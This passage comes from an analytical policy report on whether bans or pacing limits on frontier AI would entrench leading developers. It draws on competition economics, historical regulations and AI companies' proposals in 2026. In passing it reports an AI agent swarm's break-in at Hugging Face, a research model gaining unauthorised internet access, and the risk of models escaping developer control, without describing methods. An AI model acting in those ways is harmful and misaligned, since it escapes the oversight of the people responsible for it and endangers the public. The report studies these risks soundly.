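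If half of the leader's revenue came from customers who paid extra for the best model, either cap would eventually put $30 billion a year at risk. Revenue would probably shift more slowly than the scores. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) emphasises switching costs, the trouble and expense of changing supplier. A bank that had built its software around the leader's model might keep paying for it long after an equally good one appeared.

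The ban on improvement and the cap that exempts existing models both preserve the leader's advantage. Frontier models normally lose much of their value within months, when a better one appears (Schneier on Security, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, 2026). Suppose a model costs $5 billion to develop and then earns $1 billion a month after running costs. It makes a total profit of $1 billion if rivals overtake it after six months, but $31 billion if the law keeps it at the top for three years. Under such a law, the leader can also stop spending on a successor.

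This advantage depends on keeping out better foreign models and on how the law measures improvement. If the law allowed a company to match the best model already on sale, the ban on improvement would become a cap at 100, and the follower would catch up in four months.

### What a fixed cost does

The $50 million licence would cost the leader 0.08% of its annual revenue, or about seven hours of sales. It would cost the follower 6.25%, or 23 days of sales, and the newcomer 250%, or two and a half years. Much of the real cost would be staff and expertise. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process requires.

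Revenue is an imperfect guide to who can afford a licence. Safe Superintelligence, a startup with no sales, could easily pay $50 million because it has rich backers. The licence would mainly exclude newcomers without such backers.

*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a fixed cost can help the firms that stay in a market even if every firm pays the same amount. Suppose *n* equally efficient firms each earn $14.4 billion / (*n* + 1)² a year before fixed costs. Three firms would earn $900 million each, and two would earn $1.6 billion each. If fixed costs are $800 million per firm, each of the three makes a profit of $100 million. A new licence costing $100 million would reduce that profit to zero, so one firm would leave. The other two would then make $700 million each after paying for the licence.

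Hviid and Olczak assume that a firm avoids the fixed cost if it leaves the market, and that the firm that caused the cost increase stays. The second assumption usually holds for a large AI company facing a modest licence fee, but it is less likely to hold under very strict rules. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) found that safety regulation could raise or lower the industry's profits, and that overly strict rules could drive the model provider out of the market.

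### Why a ban could hurt the leaders most

Followers might catch up under a cap faster than the example suggests, because knowledge spreads between firms. Lawfare notes that Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017 and OpenAI then used it to take the lead. A follower under a cap would know that its target was achievable and could study the leader's products. It might take longer to catch up in a particular skill, though. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

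A lead can also grow by itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two competing economies with human-level AI. In some simulations the follower caught up, but in others the leader learned from using its AI widely and reinvested the profits in hardware, and the gap kept widening. If companies behave similarly, the leader could do best with no rule, and a cap would greatly harm it.

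A ban can also outlaw the leading firm's best product. The American bill's precursor list, for example, would probably outlaw GPT-6.2 Astra. Export controls had a similar effect on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with them, according to Fortune (2026).

A ban might hurt the leading firms most by lowering their market value, because investors are paying mostly for future growth. A funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion when its annualised revenue was $47 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic vaults to a $965 billion valuation with new funding* (2026). Its revenue in 2025 was less than $4.6 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026).

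Suppose a ban froze Anthropic's revenue at $47 billion and the company kept half of it as profit for ever, which is generous. An investor who wanted a return of 10% a year would pay:

0.5 × $47 billion / 0.10 = $235 billion

That is about a quarter of the May valuation. To justify the full valuation, revenue would have to quadruple to $193 billion. This is possible under a ban. You and Bye expect the leading companies' revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stop improving, as more people start using them. But a company whose investors expected it to build superintelligence would be worth much less if it could only sell more of what it already had.

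A model on the blog Bayesian Investor (2026) gives a similar result. It assumes that an international agency stops most frontier training for two years from 2028, then allows progress at about half the unregulated rate. Frontier developers immediately lose 69% of their value, chipmakers 56% and the five largest cloud companies 34%. The length of the pause hardly matters, presumably because most of the loss comes from slower progress afterwards. The cloud companies lose 33.7% if the pause lasts one year and 36.7% if it lasts four.

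The exact percentages are not very reliable. The blog's author calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary", and the model assumes that without a pause the economy would be growing by 30% a year by 2040. The order of the losses is more convincing, because Amazon and Microsoft have large businesses that don't depend on the next frontier model. A ban could therefore strengthen some established firms at the expense of others. For example, OpenAI might lose most of its value, and Microsoft, which has ample cash and customers, might hire its staff.

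Regulatory capture may also produce weak rules more often than rules that exclude rivals. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* reports interviews with 17 experts, who worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or an emphasis on the wrong goals. Dean Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies have rarely lobbied for protection from competitors in recent decades. Large firms often fight regulation, which suggests that they do not expect to profit from it.

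A ban would probably help the leading firms if it let them keep selling products that challengers couldn't legally match. A strict limit that applied equally to old and new models would more likely hurt them, and companies that do little except develop frontier models would lose most.

### Four routes to an advantage

An explicit exemption is the easiest advantage to find because it is written into the law. Researchers can list which companies are exempt and which are not, and compare successive drafts with what lobbyists asked for. An exemption for military contractors would favour companies that already had the contracts, but one for firms with low revenue helps challengers. Legislators can reduce the advantage to established firms by giving each exemption an expiry date and by binding the government itself, as most of the British draft does.

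Grandfathering, which exempts products or firms that existed before the rule, is easier to overlook because the law's wording is the same for everyone. One sign of it would be old models keeping their prices and market share for years at home but losing them quickly abroad. Another would be a rush of training just before the law took effect. The three months before the British ban took effect would be long enough for a company with 100,000 chips to finish about three training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

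The remedy is to set the same limit for old and new models, with a date by which companies must withdraw any that exceed it. The American bill's ban on possessing systems with precursor traits already has roughly this effect, but it apparently gives companies no time to comply. A deadline of six months or a year would disrupt customers less, though the leading company would keep its advantage until then.

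High compliance costs would lead small developers to abandon licence applications, move abroad or sell themselves to larger companies. A fall in the number of developers wouldn't be enough to show this effect, because expensive chips could also cause it. Researchers would need to compare a country that had the rule with a similar one that didn't, and find out what share of revenue firms of different sizes spent on compliance.

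Fees in proportion to revenue would help smaller firms. At 0.1%, the leader in the example would pay $60 million, the follower $800,000 and the newcomer $20,000. The government could also test models for free and set a deadline for its decisions. If the frontier rises by two points a month, a company that waits six months for approval falls 12 points behind. That delay matters less to a firm that already has a popular product. The published accounts of the American bill's charters mention neither a fee nor a deadline.

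Influence over who writes the tests is the hardest advantage to detect. Stigler described how Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if they served two or more and so competed with trains. An AI test could similarly favour a company, for example by accepting only that company's safety method. Signs of this would include tests that closely resembled one company's internal tests, different results for models of similar ability, and officials who later took jobs at companies whose models they had passed.

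Press reports are weaker evidence, because a report that a company lobbied an official doesn't show that the official would otherwise have written a different rule. AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* examined 100 articles about European AI law and three international summits and found 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate influence, which suggests that reports of influence are common.

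*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* recommends greater technical expertise in government, funding that doesn't come from industry, and stronger transparency and ethics rules, all of which would make regulators less dependent on the companies. Legislators could also ban testers from joining a developer for a year or two after leaving their posts. The regulator could publish its methods, pass rates and conflicts of interest immediately, but withhold the test questions until it stopped using them, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. A fixed compute limit would leave officials with far fewer decisions for companies to influence, but it would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved.

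## What earlier bans and regulations did to competition

In theory, a rule helps established firms if it leaves them something to sell that newcomers can't match. What happened in four industries mostly fits this theory, although the advantage was often smaller or didn't last as long as critics of regulation assume. In all four, lawmakers regulated products that people already used. Human cloning is closer to superintelligence in one respect, because lawmakers banned it before anyone had done it.

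### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and electronics. In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), DuPont was the largest CFC producer, with more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

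DuPont resisted CFC regulation for about 12 years. In 1975 it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, but weeks later a trade magazine quoted the chair of its board calling the ozone theory "a load of rubbish", according to Greenpeace's *Du Pont*. Consumers turned against aerosols, and the US government banned most CFC aerosols while European governments did not. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. They were also left with too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. This early ban in one country is probably a better guide to a national AI ban than the treaty that followed.

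By the late 1970s DuPont had found possible substitutes, but it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. The substitutes cost more, so customers would not switch while CFCs were legal. British scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. In 1986 DuPont's scientists concluded that growing CFC production would cause serious ozone loss, and that September the company announced its support for international limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut in production. In March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs.

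By then a ban on CFCs suited DuPont. Projections put the price of the substitutes at five to ten times that of the two main CFCs, so a producer could sell a fifth as much and still bring in at least as much revenue. Making the substitutes required advanced engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars in investment, which small producers couldn't afford. A DuPont manager later said that the industry makes money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*. Twenty years later DuPont also backed the phase-out of hydrofluorocarbons, another family of coolants.

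DuPont's executives said they had simply followed the science, and one told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects in the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that management had made the commercial choice two years earlier. DuPont's CFC patents had expired in the 1940s, according to Smith's *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (1998), so the rival explanation that the company wanted a ban because they were expiring is weak.

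DuPont didn't get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits on CFCs and restricted HCFCs, substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future CFC demand. Electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions or avoid cleaning them at all, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Falkner (2005) asked whether corporations had gained a pervasive, even hegemonic, influence over ozone policy, and these defeats are good evidence that they hadn't. Still, fewer than half a dozen large producers shared the new markets, and small producers, especially in developing countries, mostly lost out. Maxwell and Briscoe document what DuPont expected to earn but not what it earned, so the size of its gain is unclear.

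A frontier AI developer has no obvious equivalent of the new refrigerants that DuPont could sell in place of CFCs. It would also have more to lose from a ban than DuPont, whose CFCs were no longer very profitable by 1986.

### Old coal plants under the Clean Air Act

Unlike DuPont, which had to give up its product, the owners of existing American coal plants could keep running them. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, large new boilers had to meet a federal limit on sulphur dioxide, a pollutant that harms the lungs and causes acid rain. Amendments in 1977 required new power plants to cut these emissions by up to 90%, which in practice meant installing a scrubber to clean the exhaust. The rules exempted existing plants unless their owners substantially modified them.

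The exemption was valuable. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) reports that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million, plus up to $2 million a year to run. Between 2002 and 2014, companies also waited an average of 496 days for a permit to build a new coal boiler.

*Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) gives several reasons why lawmakers make such exemptions. Fitting cleaner equipment during construction is often cheaper than adding it later, and changing the rules for existing owners can seem unfair. Existing plants also have owners who can lobby, while unbuilt plants do not.

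Congress thought coal plants lasted about 30 years, so it expected the exemption to run out as they closed. Yet more than 40% of the coal boilers in use in 1977 were still running in 2018. *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) uses a new database of state pollution rules to separate the exemption's effect from that of the state rules. It estimates that the exemption made a boiler 2.4 percentage points less likely to retire in a given year, a 60% reduction, and kept it running about 1,150 more hours a year.

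These figures imply that about 4% of boilers would have retired each year without the exemption and 1.6% did so with it. If both rates were constant, the share still running after 41 years would be:

Without the exemption: 0.96⁴¹ ≈ 19%

With the exemption: 0.984⁴¹ ≈ 52%

The actual share is closer to the second figure. The constant rates are a simplification, and the estimates changed between the study's 2022 draft and its published version. The draft put the effect at 1.5 percentage points and about 800 hours, and the harm from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $65 billion a year. The published version puts that harm at $2.5 billion a year and describes its calculation as conservative. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Earlier research also found that exemptions for old equipment delay its replacement and sometimes slow environmental progress (Stavins 2005,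 *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*).

The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (2016) blames the exemption for grave and lasting harm to public health. That describes the result fairly, but Congress might not have passed the law without the exemption. The draft by Bialek and colleagues suggests that strict state rules could be a partial remedy, since the exemption distorted the market less in states that had their own strict sulphur rules.

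This evidence concerns boilers, not companies' profits or market shares. Most American electricity suppliers in 1977 were regulated local monopolies, and one company could own both exempt and new plants, so the exemption protected old equipment more clearly than it protected old firms. A 50-year-old power plant also differs from an old AI model in that its electricity is as useful as a new plant's.

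The rule about modifications may carry over more directly to AI. Because a substantial modification could end the exemption, owners had a reason not to modernise. If improving an old model ended a developer's right to sell it, the developer would have a similar reason not to fix known faults.

### Cigarettes already on sale in 2007

The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. Philip Morris USA, which makes Marlboro and had about half of the American market, supported the law. Its largest competitors, R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, opposed it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

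The critics had a point about the Act's design. Any tobacco product on the American market on 15 February 2007 could stay without FDA review. Makers of newer products generally had to show that the product was substantially equivalent to an older one, or that selling it was appropriate for the protection of public health. The second test is very hard for a new cigarette to pass. The Act also banned fruit and sweet flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, which the large companies sold in huge quantities.

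Products launched after February 2007 could also stay on sale while the FDA considered the manufacturer's application for equivalence, as long as both the launch and the application came by 22 March 2011. Companies sent in thousands of applications, many of them just before the deadline.

Limits on advertising may have helped the established brands too, because a new brand needs advertising more than Marlboro does. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites several studies in which advertising restrictions increased concentration in the cigarette and alcohol markets. Those studies concerned restrictions that came before the 2009 Act, so they are only indirect evidence about its effects.

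It is hard to show that Philip Morris gained from the Act. The company still had about half of the market ten years later, which is consistent with the law having protected it, but it had also had about half for years before the law, and the whole market shrank by roughly a third over those ten years. The company's support for the Act is reasonable evidence that it expected to do better than its rivals, or at least to avoid something worse, but doesn't establish that the Act had that effect.

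The FDA extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes in 2016 and kept the 2007 cutoff date. Hardly any e-cigarettes were on the American market in 2007, so almost every manufacturer needed full approval. The first e-cigarette to get it, in October 2021, came from a subsidiary of R.J. Reynolds, one of the companies that had fought the Act.

In the meantime, the FDA let products already on the market stay on sale without approval. Juul, a startup, launched its e-cigarette in 2015 and had around 70% of retail sales by late 2018, when Philip Morris's parent company paid $12.8 billion for a 35% stake. The stake later lost nearly all its value. Unapproved imported disposable e-cigarettes then took a large part of the market. The strict entry rule did little to protect anybody while officials weren't enforcing it.

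### Apps and websites under EU data protection law

Since 25 May 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has limited what companies may do with the personal data of people in the EU, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. It has no exemption for existing products, so if it favoured large firms, it did so mainly through the cost and legal risk of complying.

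Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. The number of apps leaving the store rose from about 100,000 a quarter to around 600,000 when the GDPR took effect. About a third of the store's apps left in the quarters around that date, but together they accounted for only about 3% of total usage.

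New apps are more important for competition. Because a new app takes time to show up in the data, Janßen and colleagues compared groups of apps at the same age, with an equation of this form:

ln(number of new apps) = effect of age + β × (1 if launched after GDPR, otherwise 0)

The estimated β of −0.639 implies that launches fell by 47%, since e^(−0.639) − 1 ≈ −0.47. Launches of apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the decline also affected popular apps.

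GDPR may not have caused all of this. The law affected developers around the world, so the study has no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after GDPR took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers left the store, compared with 38% to 50% across six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either GDPR had about as much effect in those countries as in Europe, or something else was causing apps to leave.

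Google itself may have caused the spike in app exits, because it was clearing out poor and outdated apps in the same period. On one day in March 2018, two months before the law took effect, its store lost more than 116,000 apps, which looks more like a purge by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers. The number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed that spring. Janßen and colleagues considered Google's privacy crackdowns but judged that they came too early or too late to explain the spike. They also found that apps asking for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to leave as other apps.

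The drop in launches is stronger evidence than the exits, because launches also fell by about half in Apple's store. In 2020, Google's store was still gaining only about 60,000 apps a quarter, down from roughly 200,000 before GDPR, though by then the law was only one of many possible reasons.

A fall in the number of apps doesn't by itself mean that large firms have a bigger share of the market. Johnson and colleagues measured market shares directly, among the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they scanned more than 27,000 websites as if from France and recorded which vendors each site used. Their main measure was the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the vendors' percentage shares:

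HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four equal firms would score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a monopoly would score 10,000.

| Measure | Before GDPR | Change after one week | Change by the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors per website | 14.5 | −14% | About 0% |
| Advertising vendors per website | 4.4 | −24% | −6% |
| HHI, all vendors | 146 | +17% | +1% |
| HHI, advertising vendors | 348 | +25% | +6% |

Google and Facebook accounted for the increase in concentration. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 99% of the time. Among the other vendors, concentration fell slightly. Even after the increase, concentration scores were very low by the usual standards, because a typical website uses many vendors at once.

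Most of the effect was gone within seven months. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that small vendors were less risky than they had thought. The use of vendors had also been growing before the law, which makes the later figures harder to interpret. Firmer enforcement might well have made Google's advantage last.

Other research partly supports this. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before GDPR applied to six months after. They found that every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less, so its market share rose. By contrast, Yang and Liu (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that GDPR reduced concentration among social media companies between 2015 and 2020, an effect that almost disappeared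 afterwards. This result needs some caution because the period begins three years before GDPR applied, although companies could have started to adapt early.

Yun (2024), in *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, reviewed 31 studies and concluded that the law modestly improved privacy but reduced startup activity and increased market concentration. In *GDPR* (2025), the French data regulator, CNIL, agrees that large firms find it easier to comply, but warns that most of the studies cover digital businesses such as advertising, which depend unusually heavily on personal data. CNIL enforces the law, so it has an interest in a favourable verdict, but the warning is sound. CNIL also cites an estimate that GDPR reduced the profits of technology firms in the EU by 2.1% and did not reduce their sales.

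### A ban with no incumbent to protect

In November 2001 the High Court in London ruled that British law on embryos didn't cover cloned ones. Less than three weeks later, Parliament passed the Human Reproductive Cloning Act. The Act made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place an embryo in a woman unless it had been created by fertilisation. Researchers could still clone embryos for stem-cell work if they had a licence.

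Parliament's ban on human reproductive cloning apparently gave no firm an advantage over another. Nobody was selling it, so Parliament had no existing product to exempt or market leader to protect. Fertility clinics continued to operate as before.

The law may have had little to do with that. The US has never had a federal ban on reproductive cloning, and nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby there either. Cloning was unreliable (Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts), and most scientists thought it would be wrong to try it on people, so there was very little business to compete for.

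Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but the firms trying to build it already have huge numbers of customers, and much of the same research improves their current products. A ban would therefore affect existing businesses even if it mentioned only a future system. Parliament's ban on cloning also had an unusually clear test, which was whether a doctor had placed a cloned embryo in a womb.

### Which features went with an advantage

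| Rule | Could established firms sell a substitute? | Did it exempt existing products? | Did it make entry more expensive? | Did established firms gain an advantage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC phase-out | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, though less than DuPont planned |
| Clean Air Act | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Old plants did, for decades |
| Tobacco Control Act | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Probably for cigarettes; doubtful for e-cigarettes |
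| GDPR | Not needed | No | Yes | Some did, mostly for a short time |
| British cloning ban | No | No | Nobody could enter | No sign of any |

Firms kept their advantage longest when they had a legal product that newcomers couldn't profitably match. Some had one because of an exemption, but DuPont had no exemption and benefited from its skill in making substitutes. Compliance costs alone seem to have had a weaker effect, at least while regulators enforced the law lightly.

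Five cases can't establish this as a rule. Every regulation among them that helped established firms also made entry more expensive, so the cases can't show what an exemption would do without that cost. The measures also differ from case to case. They include the age of boilers, expected profits and market shares, and only some are close to what a competition authority would want to know.

The choice of cases probably also exaggerates the advantage. People study DuPont and Philip Morris partly because it is surprising when a company supports regulation of its own product. Including Prohibition, which stopped American brewers from selling ordinary beer for 13 years, would make bans look far worse for incumbents.

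More cases would help only if they resembled an AI ban, and chemical phase-outs differ from one because they concern products that scientists can identify in a laboratory and that change little from year to year. The British draft's treatment of existing models is fairly close to the coal exemption, but AI models go out of date much faster. The American bill's ban on precursor traits would remove products that companies already sell, without an exemption or a ready substitute. None of these five laws did that to an industry that was still growing quickly.

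## What AI companies have asked for and done

No leading AI developer appears to have endorsed either ban bill. But several now say AI is moving too fast, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked for limits that would apply to them. These requests are more likely to succeed than they were in the autumn, because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, as Stanton (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

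Anthropic wants a legal limit on the pace of AI development and has adopted a small voluntary one, while OpenAI mostly wants developers to agree on limits among themselves. A legal pace limit differs from a ban because it lets companies build the product, but more slowly. A voluntary limit lasts only as long as the company wants it to. A call for international rules, such as the appeal that AI chief executives made to the United Nations in September, binds nobody until governments agree on a text.

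### Anthropic's speed limit

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a ban. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

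In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

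The November essay turned this into an outline for a federal law with five parts. Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators would get roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes most of the outline's wording.

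The fourth part, the speed limit, would bar anyone from using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after it was trained. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The fifth part, as summarised in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), would block training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. According to Parekh, the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

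The waiting period is the closest any company has come to the ban on recursive self-improvement that Casar wants for the "skinny bill". It is much milder, because the company can keep using its previous model for research and can use the new one after the wait. But it is far easier to apply than a phrase like "greatly accelerate". Apart from the difficulty of deciding what counts as "significantly greater", inspectors would only have to establish when a model finished training and what staff did with it afterwards.

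Amodei also wants a federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that obeying such a law shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness. Amodei's essay also supports three bills on chips: the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment; the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China; and the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips.

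### How much time a waiting period buys

Amodei argued in a September essay that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His waiting period would probably add much less time than that. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

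Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked at superintelligence itself. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delay is modest because research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Each day of waiting buys 2.6 days of delay in the shorter case and 2.1 in the longer one. Even at the second rate, a delay of one year would take:

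365 / 2.1 ≈ 174 days of waiting

That is nearly six months for each new model, about twice the longest initial period that Amodei suggests. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI progress speeds up, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. Both results would be wrong if AI contributed much more or less to research than that model assumes.

### OpenAI's limit without a number

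Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Amodei's first essay on the day it appeared and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Three days later Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but he wrote that pacing is not stopping, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow AI down*. He also said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an antitrust waiver, which Amodei thought companies would need before they could coordinate.

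On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" and also says that building smarter AI is imperative. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

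The proposal in that last statement assumes that companies will build superintelligence and addresses only how far it should exceed human ability, whereas both ban bills would make building it illegal. A campaigner could still fairly quote the statement back to OpenAI, because it sounds like support for a ban. OpenAI's essay also doesn't give a number for the limit or say who would enforce it. As a result, no one can tell whether OpenAI's current models are near the limit, and the limit would depend on a promise between competitors, which is awkward under competition law.

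Parekh notes that Amodei credited OpenAI for proposing to measure capability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to measure during training, so a limit based on it could stop a training run partway through. But it doesn't compare a model with people, so someone would still have to decide which score meant that a model was too far above human ability.

### The other developers

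According to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026), the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, had also publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay by the end of the day. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did so that weekend. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing that frontier AI development needs pacing commits a company to very little, and neither Google DeepMind nor xAI seems to have followed with a proposal as specific as Anthropic's.

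Meta's position is less clear, because Mark Zuckerberg isn't among the chief executives whom Parekh lists as agreeing. In July 2025 he announced that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, which is roughly the opposite of what Sanders and Sobel want. Some of the people developing AI are more worried. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Its supporters include Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta had made chief scientist of its superintelligence lab, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Zhao wrote that it would work only if countries did it together. The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, let alone call for a ban, and the signatories were speaking for themselves rather than their employers.

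### What the companies did

Anthropic's actions are the easiest to check against its words, because Amodei listed them. The company delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). It also paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which delayed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following.

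Anthropic will also keep each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for 14 days after training. Weeks earlier, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the threshold it had set, a question on which it had said little in August.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. That is fair commercially, since six weeks is about a third of a four-month lead, but the safety benefit looks tiny. Lifland's modelling gives a median delay of two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because smaller experiments, which produce much of the progress, continue while the big run waits. The 14-day wait has a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about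 two weeks if the company keeps it up throughout.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was almost speechless at Anthropic's 14-day wait. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from a decisive level of capability, so the waits would total at most 84 days. His complaint that this is too short is reasonable if the wait is Anthropic's whole answer to the danger, but less so if it is a trial run for a law, as Amodei presents it.

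Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, after dipping below their offer price the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors don't seem to have considered the delay a serious sacrifice.

OpenAI has also paused training, for different reasons. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a halt to the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got limited access to the internet. In August, OpenAI had announced a two-week pause of some training after the break-in at Hugging Face. Both pauses were real and probably expensive. The September pause came days after an accident, so it is weak evidence of whether Altman would slow down when nothing had gone wrong. Google DeepMind does not appear to have slowed down. Constantin reported that on 29 November, less than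 three months after Hassabis backed a slower pace, the company credited self-improvement for Gemini's latest leap.

### The bill Anthropic showed to Congress

In October, Politico obtained a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating privately to congressional offices. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but developers could pay them as long as payment didn't depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

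"Imminent" is the most important word there. The Hugging Face agents did little economic damage, so to stop a similar model, an official would have had to show that the next incident would be vastly worse and was about to happen. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. If so, the draft would have done more to protect Anthropic from regulators than from rivals.

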